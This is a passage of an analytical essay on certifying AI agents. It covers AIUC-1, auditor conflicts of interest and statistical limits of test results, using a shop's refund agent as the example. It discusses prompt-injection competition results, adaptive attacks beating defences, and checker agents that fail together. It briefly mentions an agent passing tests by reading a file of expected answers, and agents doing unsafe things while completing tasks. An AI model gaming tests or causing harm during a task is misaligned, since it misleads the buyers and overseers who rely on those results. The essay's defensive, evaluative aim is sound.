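An auditor checks the other 45 requirements by reviewing evidence from the vendor. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits under the scheme, this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. For a payment limit, it may be better evidence than a test, because the auditor can see whether the software enforces the limit. Other requirements are weaker, either because they are optional, like the one for flagging high-risk outputs to a person, or because documentation is enough to meet them. The two under "Society", for example,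 let a vendor either implement or document its safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse.

AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The auditor reviews which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits, and the records of its tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent act without authority, reach restricted data, or make decisions outside its scope. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so the vendor can leave it out.

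These checks cover some of the shop's worst risks, but they don't measure how often the agent applies the returns policy correctly. An agent that politely refused every valid claim might pass all six kinds of test. The customer-defined test comes closest to filling this gap, because it covers the high-risk outputs on the agent's list of risks, which could include wrong refund decisions. A shop that wants a success rate like the 95% in the refund certificate would have to ask for it.

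The published requirements also set no pass mark, which leaves open how many tests an agent can fail and still pass overall. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, explains in *What is AIUC-1* that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, instead describe an all-or-nothing result, in which an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't.

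The number of tests is not very informative without the number of failures. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, announced in August that its agent platform aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900 technical tests. If 900 independent tests produced no failures, the failure rate would probably be below 0.33%. But if those tests were divided equally among six kinds of risk, the bound for each kind would be only 2%. The tests may not be independent either. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios and points out that many of them are versions of the same attack. (Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits when companies want more tests.)

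Sigman (2026) reports in *What is AIUC-1* that certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's controls, helps the vendor close them, and tests the agent. An auditor then examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews everything before issuing the certificate. The certificate lasts twelve months, with tests every quarter. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, such as a deadline for fixing the problem. A shop should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results rather than assume that a current certificate means the agent passed them.

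ElevenLabs was the first certified company, according to Mindgard. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that its agents for audit and advisory work had also been certified. Its auditor was Schellman (2026), which had become the scheme's first authorised auditor in February. BSI, the British standards company, also offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba received full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, whose customer-service agents do work fairly similar to the shop's.

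### Where the conflicts of interest arise

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns about this arrangement. The vendor decides which agent to certify and how much of the agent's surroundings to include. The vendor also chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

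The choice of scope can mislead a buyer even when everyone follows the rules. A vendor could certify its refund agent with a tool that only looks up orders, then sell it to shops with a payment tool attached. The certificate would be accurate but wouldn't cover the payment tool, which is the part that can lose money. Zeltser recommends checking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit included. He also criticises AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent". AIUC's filing proposes a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary and a long list of components an assessment should identify, including prompts, permissions and memory. Buyers would benefit if every AIUC-1 certificate came with that list filled in.

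AIUC itself tells financial institutions not to rely on a provider's certificate alone. It argues in its filing that such certificates do not show whether a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that the institution remains accountable for its own deployment. The advice is sound, but a small shop has nobody to do the further review it requires.

Letting vendors choose their auditor creates a different problem. Audit firms want repeat business, and a vendor can take next year's audit elsewhere if this year's was too strict. Zeltser thinks that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's controls, and that the same could happen here. Even without asking for a favourable finding, a vendor can choose a firm known for accepting thin evidence.

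AIUC runs all of its own tests, so vendors can't shop around for a more lenient tester to run them. But AIUC earns more if more agents pass, and no second tester routinely checks its results. Zeltser reports that another security researcher, Zack Korman, sees conflicts of interest at every step of this chain. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

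Sigman's account of the process includes another conflict of interest, although he doesn't present it as one. He says AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it tests their agents. A company that has helped a vendor fix its agent will be reluctant to find that the fixes don't work. International rules forbid bodies that certify management systems from advising the same client on how to meet the standard. AIUC could adopt a similar rule and leave the preparatory work to others.

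AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a new way to extract refunds, every certified refund agent could have the same weakness, and each shop would wrongly take reassurance from the other shops' certificates.

### Insurance as a check on the certifier

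AIUC's main reply to the charge of conflicting interests is that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies a bad agent that then causes an insured loss, it loses money too. The notes to the interview with Dattani say this gives the tester "skin in the game". An ordinary auditor may lose its reputation after a bad audit, but it doesn't normally pay part of every claim.

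The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurance carrier. A partner company issues the policy and pays the claims, and Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC designs the insurance, sets the price and earns a commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low. AIUC may therefore lose some commission after a bad year, but its partner bears the insured losses.

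A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a certifier is deciding whether to approve a doubtful agent. If it looks only at the money from this one agent, it will refuse when

> s × q × L > G

where G is what it earns by approving the agent, q is the chance of a claim, L is the size of the claim, and s is the share of the claim that the certifier bears.

Suppose a certifier would earn $65,000 in fees and commission by approving an agent that has a 20% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $200,000, so a certifier that bore all of it would refuse. A certifier that bore only 5% would have an expected cost of $10,000 and would make money by approving the agent. With these invented figures, approval stops being profitable when the certifier bears about a third of the loss.

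This leaves out AIUC's future business, which may be worth much more than any one certificate. A carrier that keeps paying claims on badly tested agents can demand stricter tests, raise its prices or end the partnership. That risk could make AIUC careful even if its direct share of each loss is small. But the carrier first has to notice the problem, and claims may arrive long after AIUC has collected its fees.

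Some failures will never lead to an insurance claim. Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy after certification, so AIUC may certify agents it doesn't insure. Small losses can also go unclaimed. If the refund agent wrongly denies forty customers $60 refunds, most of them will complain or shop elsewhere, and nobody will file a claim with the insurer. Insurance therefore gives a certifier more reason to look for rare, expensive failures than for frequent small ones.

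AIUC could make its argument easier to check by publishing how many certified agents it insures, how much of its income depends on claims, and whether premiums are higher for agents with worse test results. If premiums hardly vary with the results, the people pricing the risk apparently don't find the tests very informative, or AIUC admits only agents with similar results.

Claims will provide evidence slowly. If fifty insured agents go a year without a claim, the true rate could still be nearly 6% a year. If certified agents have claims at a rate of 2% a year and uncertified ones at 4%, an insurer would need to observe about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the calculation used earlier for renewals. Even then the comparison might be unfair, because careful vendors may be more likely to seek certification.

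AIUC could allow a quicker check by publishing how many agents it has refused, suspended or asked to retest, and by letting an independent laboratory repeat its tests on a random sample of certified agents. If the laboratory regularly found failures that AIUC had missed, that would show that the prospect of insurance losses had not made AIUC careful enough.

### Schemes that assess the company

The older schemes have more independent oversight but provide less evidence about any particular agent. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, might check that the refund agent's vendor has assigned responsibility for risks, keeps records and reviews its mistakes. Sigman says ISO/IEC 42001 covers governance across an organisation and AIUC-1 covers a specific deployment, and he recommends both.

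Under ISO/IEC 42001, a separate organisation can accredit the bodies that issue certificates. Schellman, for example, is accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation board that doesn't sell AI insurance. AIUC-1 has no such outside body, since AIUC decides who may audit against its own standard. Outside accreditation would be an improvement, but it wouldn't remove the auditor's interest in keeping clients, because companies also choose and pay their ISO auditors.

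The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that helped develop AIUC-1, has its own programme, STAR for AI. A company can publish its answers to a questionnaire about its AI controls, and a higher level also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both levels mainly concern the company's controls, so a shop could not learn from them how often a refund agent makes mistakes.

In October 2026 AIUC joined with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combined assurance for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

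A SOC 2 report might show that the vendor controls which employees can change its software and protects customers' data. AIUC-1 would add tests of the agent itself. The AICPA's involvement could also bring in many more accounting firms and make agent certificates familiar to buyers who already ask for SOC 2.

It is less likely to solve the problem of incentives. The client also chooses and pays the auditor for SOC 2, and Zeltser traces two of his three concerns about AIUC-1 to SOC 2. Accountants have professional rules on independence, which may restrain an individual firm, but they would not give the shop a second opinion on AIUC's tests.

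| Scheme | What it assesses | Does it test the agent? | Who oversees the auditors? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its controls | Yes, every quarter | AIUC | In use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Not required | Accreditation bodies | In use |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | No | AICPA | In use |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | The company's controls and the agent | Yes, through AIUC-1 | AICPA and AIUC | Launched October 2026 |

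### Privacy seals and adverse selection

No study has yet compared how certified and uncertified agents later perform. Older certificates offer some evidence of what can go wrong. The TRUSTe privacy seal is a useful case because websites displayed it to reassure strangers.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that held TRUSTe's seal with sites that didn't. He used results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested several hundred thousand sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. It rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it was not due only to simple personal pages, which rarely cause trouble and rarely seek certification.

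Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to hide were the most eager to get the seal. Unlike well-known retailers, dubious sites needed it to win customers' trust, and TRUSTe's checks were not strict enough to keep them out. A competing seal from BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it had a small positive value.

The same thing could happen with refund agents. Suppose there are 1,000 on the market and 100 are unsafe. Vendors of unsafe agents are more eager to be certified, so 60% of them apply, compared with 30% of the others, which gives 60 unsafe applicants and 270 safe ones. If every safe agent passes and the test also passes 80% of the unsafe ones, 48 of the 318 certified agents are unsafe. That is 15%, compared with 10% in the whole market, so a certified agent is more likely to be unsafe than an average one. If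 the test still passes every safe agent but only 10% of the unsafe ones, about 2% of the certified agents are unsafe, and certification becomes evidence of safety.

AIUC-1 should do better than TRUSTe in this respect, because it tests the agent by attacking it and repeats the tests every quarter. A high price alone would not be enough, since a vendor with an unsafe agent may be willing to pay it. Large companies may also seek certification for reasons unrelated to risk, such as requests from their customers' purchasing departments.

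SiteAdvisor mostly measured dangers that the privacy seal was not meant to certify. Edelman's results therefore show that a buyer who took the seal as a general sign of trustworthiness would have been misled. A shop could make the same mistake by taking an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence that the agent decides refunds correctly. The results don't show that getting a seal made a site worse, because Edelman compared sites at a single point in time and did not assign seals at random.

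In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. Buyers could not easily notice, because a site's seal looked the same whether or not anyone had checked the site that year. Publishing the date and result of every quarterly AIUC-1 test would let buyers see when one was missed.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

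The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do under AIUC-1.

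The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half continued under the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, so a factory could no longer reward a favourable report. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

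Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered and not just the auditors' character.

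The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely pollution readings usually vary. The reduction was modest, but it shows that more honest reports led some factories to change what they did.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It also took place in a system with widespread false reporting, and nobody has shown anything similar among AIUC-1's auditors. The 80% figure therefore can't be used to predict what the same reforms would achieve for agents. The trial does show that an independent firm can produce very unreliable reports when the company it inspects controls its income, and that changing this can help.

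AIUC could copy part of the reform by collecting the audit fee from the vendor and assigning one of its accredited auditors at random. It has only a few auditors so far, so a vendor might often get the same firm again, but the vendor would no longer choose it. Random assignment would not help with the tests that AIUC runs itself, which need a second laboratory.

The surprise measurements used on factories may be easier to make on agents. A smokestack's emissions change from day to day, so a second reading taken a week later may differ even if both are honest. A second laboratory can run the same version of a refund agent on the same tasks hundreds of times if the vendor has kept that version available, though it would still have to allow for variation between runs. Checking an auditor's judgement of documents is harder, because two honest people may disagree about whether a vendor's complaints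 policy is adequate.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could make factories accept the new rules. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor could switch to a more convenient scheme. Large buyers could discourage this by accepting only certificates from schemes that assign auditors. An insurer could make the same demand, and would have a clearer financial reason than the vendor or the auditor.

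### What public rules require

Most public rules do not require anything like the refund certificate. Some apply to an AI system, others to a model or a company, and they often leave the assessment to the company itself.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to certification in the ordinary sense. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The assessment covers the whole system, which could be an agent, and not just the model inside it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

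For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider may do this assessment itself. An outside body must take part in some cases, including certain biometric systems and products that already need an outside inspection. A certificate from such a body for a listed use can be valid for up to four years. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial change, but unlike AIUC-1, the Act doesn't require adversarial tests every three months.

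The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Mindgard adds that an AIUC-1 certificate would not by itself show compliance with the Act, although some of the evidence could be used for both.

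Two California bills from 2025 dealt more directly with certifiers. One of them, SB 813, would as introduced have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits over harm their AI caused. Certifiers' incentives would matter much more under such a law. A vendor can already mislead customers with a lax certificate, but the certificate could then also make it harder for an injured customer to recover damages.

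As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. That could help a shop discover that an auditor had approved several bad agents. But enrolment would not show that an auditor was competent, and the bill would not have changed who paid the auditors.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit what an agent can do, make named people responsible for it, and test it before deployment. It recommends testing the whole agent, including its use of tools, which fits the shop's needs better than testing the model alone. But the framework doesn't create a certifier or a public list of agents that have passed.

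In the United States, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative supports the development of technical standards for agents, including ways to identify them and keep them secure, but it does not certify agents. With common standards, two laboratories could test a refund agent against the same requirements, and a shop could compare their results. Common standards would also weaken AIUC's position as the author of the standard it tests against.

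Pooled audits, in which several institutions share the work of examining one supplier, would also change who pays. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance on AI discusses them, according to AIUC's filing. Shops could do something similar through a trade association. If 500 shops each contributed $200, they could commission $100,000 worth of tests of the most popular refund agents. The laboratory would then depend on the shops for its next contract, and a vendor could not take its business elsewhere after a bad result. The association would need access to each agent, and some shops would wait for others to pay, but the shops choosing the laboratory would be the ones that lose money when its results are wrong.

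## What a certificate can promise

Even a strict certifier with no conflicts of interest can promise only what its evidence supports, and buyers often take a certificate to mean more. A certifier can report that the refund agent passed its tests, but no realistic number of test runs can show that the agent is safe to use in a buyer's shop.

### Five promises

The table orders the promises a certifier might make by how much each one commits it to.

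| Promise | Evidence needed | Assumption that carries most of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| This version passed these tests | Complete records of the runs | The scoring was correct |
| Its success rate on tasks like these is probably above a bound | Many different tasks, drawn by a stated rule | The tasks are a fair sample of the kind they stand for |
| Its maker follows stated controls | Repeated inspection of code, settings and records | The auditor saw the vendor's usual practice |
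| It will perform in your deployment | Results on the buyer's own requests, or results for each type of request and the buyer's mix | Next month's requests will be like the ones tested |
| It will not cause serious harm | Limits on what the agent can do, and an analysis of every route to serious harm | Nobody has overlooked a route |

A promise that version 3.2 passed covers only a past result. Because the promise stays true whatever happens later, it is of little use on its own.

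A bound on the success rate also covers tasks the laboratory didn't run, but only if they are drawn in the same way. If three employees of the laboratory made up all 200 refund tasks, the bound applies to the tasks those three people would tend to make up, which differ from the requests any shop's customers make.

A promise about the vendor's controls doesn't include the two weaker promises, since a vendor could follow every control and still sell an agent that gets a fifth of its decisions wrong. It ranks above a success rate only because it covers the vendor's conduct over many months, including updates that nobody has tested yet.

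A certifier cannot promise how an agent will perform in a particular shop without knowing something about that shop. A general certificate cannot include that information, but the owner can partly compensate by weighting the published results by her own mix of requests.

A high success rate is poor evidence that an agent won't cause serious harm, because an agent can finish its task and do damage along the way. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and supporting software on 328 workplace tasks, each with a risk built in. The agents did something unsafe in 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68%), and in 4,344 of those they still completed the authorised task. A certifier who checked only whether the task was completed would therefore have passed nearly all of the unsafe runs. *AgentS4D* designed its tasks to provoke unsafe behaviour, so the 68% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

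*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that testing can never establish the assurance that safety-critical uses need, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. This argument is convincing for an agent with broad access to a hospital's systems, but it is less of a problem for a refund agent that can only look up orders, make small payments and pass cases to an employee. A wrong decision by the refund agent could cost the shop a lot of money in only a few ways, even though the agent could reach that decision in many ways.

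### From certificate to deployment

An owner who relies on the refund certificate is making an argument, usually without noticing. Its premises are:

1. **Same system.** The agent in her shop is the version the laboratory tested, with the same instructions, tools and permissions.
2. **Similar tasks.** Her customers' requests are like the laboratory's tasks.
3. **Earned passes.** The agent passed by deciding refunds correctly, not by finding the answers or benefiting from faulty scoring.
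4. **Enough runs.** The result is not a matter of luck.
5. **No relevant change.** Nothing that matters has changed since the test, either in the agent or in what customers ask of it.

She concludes that the agent will get about the same proportion of her requests right as it did in the test. The table shows what she loses if one premise fails and the others hold.

| Premise that fails | Example | What she can no longer conclude | What she can still conclude |
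|---|---|---|---|
| Same system | An employee has connected the loyalty-points system | Anything firm about her own copy | The tested version does well on such requests |
| Similar tasks | A third of her customers write in Spanish | The success rate in her shop | The success rate on the laboratory's kind of task |
| Earned passes | The agent opened a file of expected decisions | That the agent can decide refunds at all | The harness recorded these scores |
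| Enough runs | The laboratory ran 20 tasks once each | That the success rate is above a useful bound | The agent passed those 20 tasks |
| No relevant change | The vendor switched models in April | That the agent performs this well now | It performed this well when tested |

A failed premise doesn't show that the agent is bad. It removes the reason for believing that it is good.

The owner cannot check most of this herself. She has to trust the certifier about the earned passes and the number of runs. Software can compare her copy's settings with the certified ones, though it may not detect a change inside a model hosted on someone else's servers. Only she can judge whether the tasks resemble her customers' requests. That resemblance is usually the weakest premise, because so little is known about how well test scores carry over to deployment.

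Small doubts also add up. If she is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are unrelated, she should be only 59% sure that all five hold. Even if they do, they don't rule out serious harm, because an agent that gets 95% of refunds right might do anything in the other 5%.

### Two certificates for the refund agent

Suppose the laboratory has finished its work. The agent decided correctly in 1,900 of 2,000 attempts, resisted 300 different attacks, and has a payment tool whose code enforces the $100 limit. The vendor's marketing department would like a certificate such as this:

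> Independent testing proves that this refund agent is 95% accurate and secure against manipulation. Shops can safely connect it to their payment systems.

Every part of it goes beyond the evidence. It doesn't give a version or an expiry date, so the owner cannot tell whether her copy is the one tested. "95% accurate" doesn't specify the tasks. "Secure against manipulation" is a claim about all attacks based on 300 that failed. The last sentence is a promise about shops the laboratory has never seen.

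The evidence would support this one:

> The laboratory tested version 3.2 of the refund agent in the configuration whose hash appears below. The agent reached the decision required by the written returns policy in 1,900 of 2,000 attempts (ten at each of 200 tasks). On tasks drawn by the same published rule, its success rate is probably between 92.5% and 97.5%. On the 40 tasks that involve a forged receipt, it was right in 352 of 400 attempts. The agent made no improper payment in 300 different attacks of the kinds listed in the report, but the testers did not adapt their attacks to this agent. The laboratory read the payment tool's code and found that the tool rejects any payment above $100. These results apply to requests in English about orders of up to $100. The laboratory has not estimated the agent's success rate in any particular shop, and it does not state that the agent will never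 cause a serious loss. This certificate expires on 31 March, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends something similar for robots and other AI systems with bodies. An assessor should state what the system can do, for which tasks and under which conditions, which criteria it has met, on what evidence and assumptions, and which changes call for a new assessment.

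The supported version also states that the agent got 12% of the attempts with forged receipts wrong, and a shop with many dishonest customers might reject the agent for that reason. The vendor will therefore prefer to advertise the shorter text. A certifier could deal with this by allowing the vendor to use only one approved summary, such as "Version 3.2 got 95% right on 200 refund tasks; valid to 31 March".

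### The same rate at a larger scale

A certificate can be good enough for one shop but not for everyone affected by the agent. If a laboratory has shown that the agent makes a certain mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, a shop with 1,000 requests a month should expect at most ten such mistakes. If 100 similar shops use the agent, the same bound allows 1,000 mistakes a month. If each mistake costs $100, that is $100,000 a month. Each owner might accept her share, but an insurer covering all 100 shops would want a much lower bound.

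Scale matters even more for a failure that must not happen at all. If request i has a chance pᵢ of causing it, and the requests are independent, then

> chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a failure has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on each request, a single shop has about a 10% chance of seeing it in a month. Across the 100 shops, at least one such failure is almost certain that month, and about ten are expected.

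*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to try to forecast failures that a small test would miss. For each prompt, it estimates the chance that the model will give a dangerous answer, which may be small but above zero, rather than recording only whether the model gives one. The paper finds that the highest of these chances grows in a regular way with the number of prompts, so it can be extrapolated to larger sets of prompts. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, the paper used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value.

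That would be useful as a warning to a certifier, but it is too rough for a certificate, because the true rate could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Most of the experiments relied on the model's internal probabilities, which an outside laboratory may not be able to see.

### Agents in sequence and agents that check each other

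A refund may take five steps: reading the complaint, finding the order, applying the policy, paying, and writing to the customer. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all five succeed together only

> 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise five certified components at 95% each, and the shop would see almost one refund in four go wrong.

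The failures may well be related, however. The whole sequence succeeds 95% of the time if all five steps fail on the same difficult requests, but only 75% of the time if no two steps fail on the same request. Overlapping failures therefore help when every step has to work. Without knowing how the failures are related, a certifier can promise at most 75%. With weaker components, the guaranteed minimum can fall to zero, as it does for four steps that each succeed 75% of the time.

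When one agent checks another, by contrast, independent failures help. Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and a second agent would miss an error on 5% of requests. If their failures were independent, a wrong decision would get past the second agent on only 0.25% of requests. That is a good reason to buy a second agent, but not one that runs on the same model, because the two would probably fail on many of the same requests.

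Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption by having one agent hand work to another in 18,000 trials. Fixed rules, rather than a model, scored the results. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the trials where at least one failed. With that much overlap, the two refund agents would fail together on about 4.7% of requests, nearly 19 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and the second agent would add hardly anything.

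That calculation is only a rough guide, because the figure it uses comes from agents that hand over work rather than review it. Some of the failures may also have coincided because the second agent received bad work from the first. But failures coincided significantly less often when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model probably played a part. Using another company's model made no further detectable difference.

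Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to certify a sequence of steps without assuming that they succeed or fail independently. The certifier records how often combinations of steps succeed together and calculates the lowest overall success rate compatible with those records. For one set of four-step data, more detailed records raised this minimum from 25% to 41%, which is a sound guarantee but still too low to help much in selling the agent.

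For the refund agent, it is easier to run all five steps together and score the final result. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations adopting agents, similarly recommends treating agents that work together as a single system when authorising them.

### People who look for failures

A success rate on ordinary tasks is an average over customers who mostly just want their money back, while a thief needs only one request that works. Suppose one in 1,000 possible messages would make the agent pay someone who never bought anything. Honest customers will rarely send one by accident, so the measured failure rate will be tiny. But someone who finds such a message can send it every day and post it online for others.

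Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that well-known agent benchmarks measure what agents can accomplish and do not by themselves measure resistance to attack. To measure that resistance, a certifier has to pay people to attack the agent.

In one public competition, more than 400 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition, reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 of them for an even chance of at least one success against the most resistant model, and eight against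 the least resistant. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer.

Adversarial testing can therefore reveal faults for the vendor to repair and show which of two agents is harder to attack, but it cannot show that an agent is secure. Resistance to a fixed list of attacks is especially weak evidence of security. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, it resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the attack success rate rose sharply once the testers designed new attacks for it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for defences on a small model. Some defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, although the researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on cases they already knew to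 be vulnerable.

A certifier could make such results more useful by reporting how much effort went into the attack. "Three experienced testers spent 40 hours each trying to obtain an improper payment and did not succeed" is more informative to the owner than "passed 300 attacks". With payments limited to $100, few thieves would find that much work worthwhile. This reasoning fails if one person finds a successful attack and thousands use it, which is a good reason for the shop to also limit the number of refunds per customer and per day.

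### For and against modest certificates

The supported certificate above disclaims nearly everything the owner wanted to know. There is still a good case for it.

Excluding bad agents is much easier than certifying good ones. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% has less than one chance in a million of scoring 95% on 200 independent tasks. The laboratory cannot reliably distinguish an agent at 95% from one at 94%, but the owner may not care about that difference, and she would care very much about buying the one at 80%. Results from the same tasks under the same rules also let her compare vendors. Without them, she would have only the demonstrations each vendor chose to make its own agent look good.

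A modest certificate can also supply the terms of a contractual guarantee, though it is not itself a guarantee. It defines a version, a type of task and a wrong decision, which are otherwise easy to argue about. The shop and the vendor could agree that the vendor will refund its fees if more than 20 of 200 randomly chosen decisions are wrong. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would trigger the refund only about one time in a thousand, whereas an agent at 85% would trigger it about 97% of the time.

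The best argument against modest certificates is that people act on them as though they promised more, even when the certificates are accurate. Suppose the agent makes 50 wrong decisions a month, and an employee who reviews every decision catches 40 of them, so 10 reach customers. The owner then gets an accurate certificate and decides that she no longer needs the reviews. All 50 mistakes now reach customers each month, even though the agent is no worse than before.

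More careful wording will not fully prevent this, because a busy owner may see only the logo, and vendors have an incentive to make the logo large and the conditions small. People can also rely on a certificate for uses it was never meant to cover. Syed and colleagues warn that safeguards suited to low-risk uses end up in high-risk ones because deployment moves faster than risk assessment. For example, a certificate for $100 refunds could reassure a company that wants the same agent to approve $10,000 insurance claims.

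Whether a certificate does more good than harm depends mainly on what it replaces. If a shop owner would otherwise have trusted a demonstration, even a narrow certificate is an improvement. If it replaces careful review by people who know the shop, it may do more harm than good. A certifier can't control what the certificate replaces, but it can avoid encouraging owners to drop careful review by stating how many wrong decisions to expect per 1,000 requests, which is harder to misread than "95%".

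### Safety cases, limits, pilots and insurance

Other forms of assurance can support promises that a certificate can't.

| Form of assurance | What the buyer gets | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A measured result for a named version on stated tasks | Whether the shop's requests are similar |
| Safety case | An argument that the risk in a given use is acceptable | Dangers nobody thought of |
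| Limit enforced while the agent runs | Software that blocks a stated action | Harm through permitted actions |
| Supervised pilot | The agent's record in this shop, with people watching | Rare events and later changes |
| Insurance | Money after a covered loss | Losses the policy excludes |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrong payments will cost the shop no more than $2,000 in an average month. This limit would follow from three facts: the shop gets 1,000 requests a month, the agent wrongly pays at most 2% of them, and no payment can exceed $100. The shop's records establish the first, tests support the second, and inspection of the payment tool establishes the third, so anyone who doubts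 the claim can see which number to question.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a system is safe, that it is safe under certain constraints, and that it is safe because of what it cannot do. The $100 limit supports a claim of the third kind, and it is the strongest part of the shop's argument because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

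But a safety case covers only the dangers its authors list. The example above leaves out customers' private data, so it could be correct and still miss the worst thing the agent might do. A safety case also needs maintenance. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes managed by people, and that AI agents put all three assumptions in doubt.

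Limits enforced while the agent runs can replace some statistical promises with much firmer ones. It takes 300 clean runs to show that the agent refunds the same order twice in fewer than 1% of cases. A payment tool that blocks second refunds prevents this mistake altogether, provided the tool works and the agent has no other way to pay. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account.

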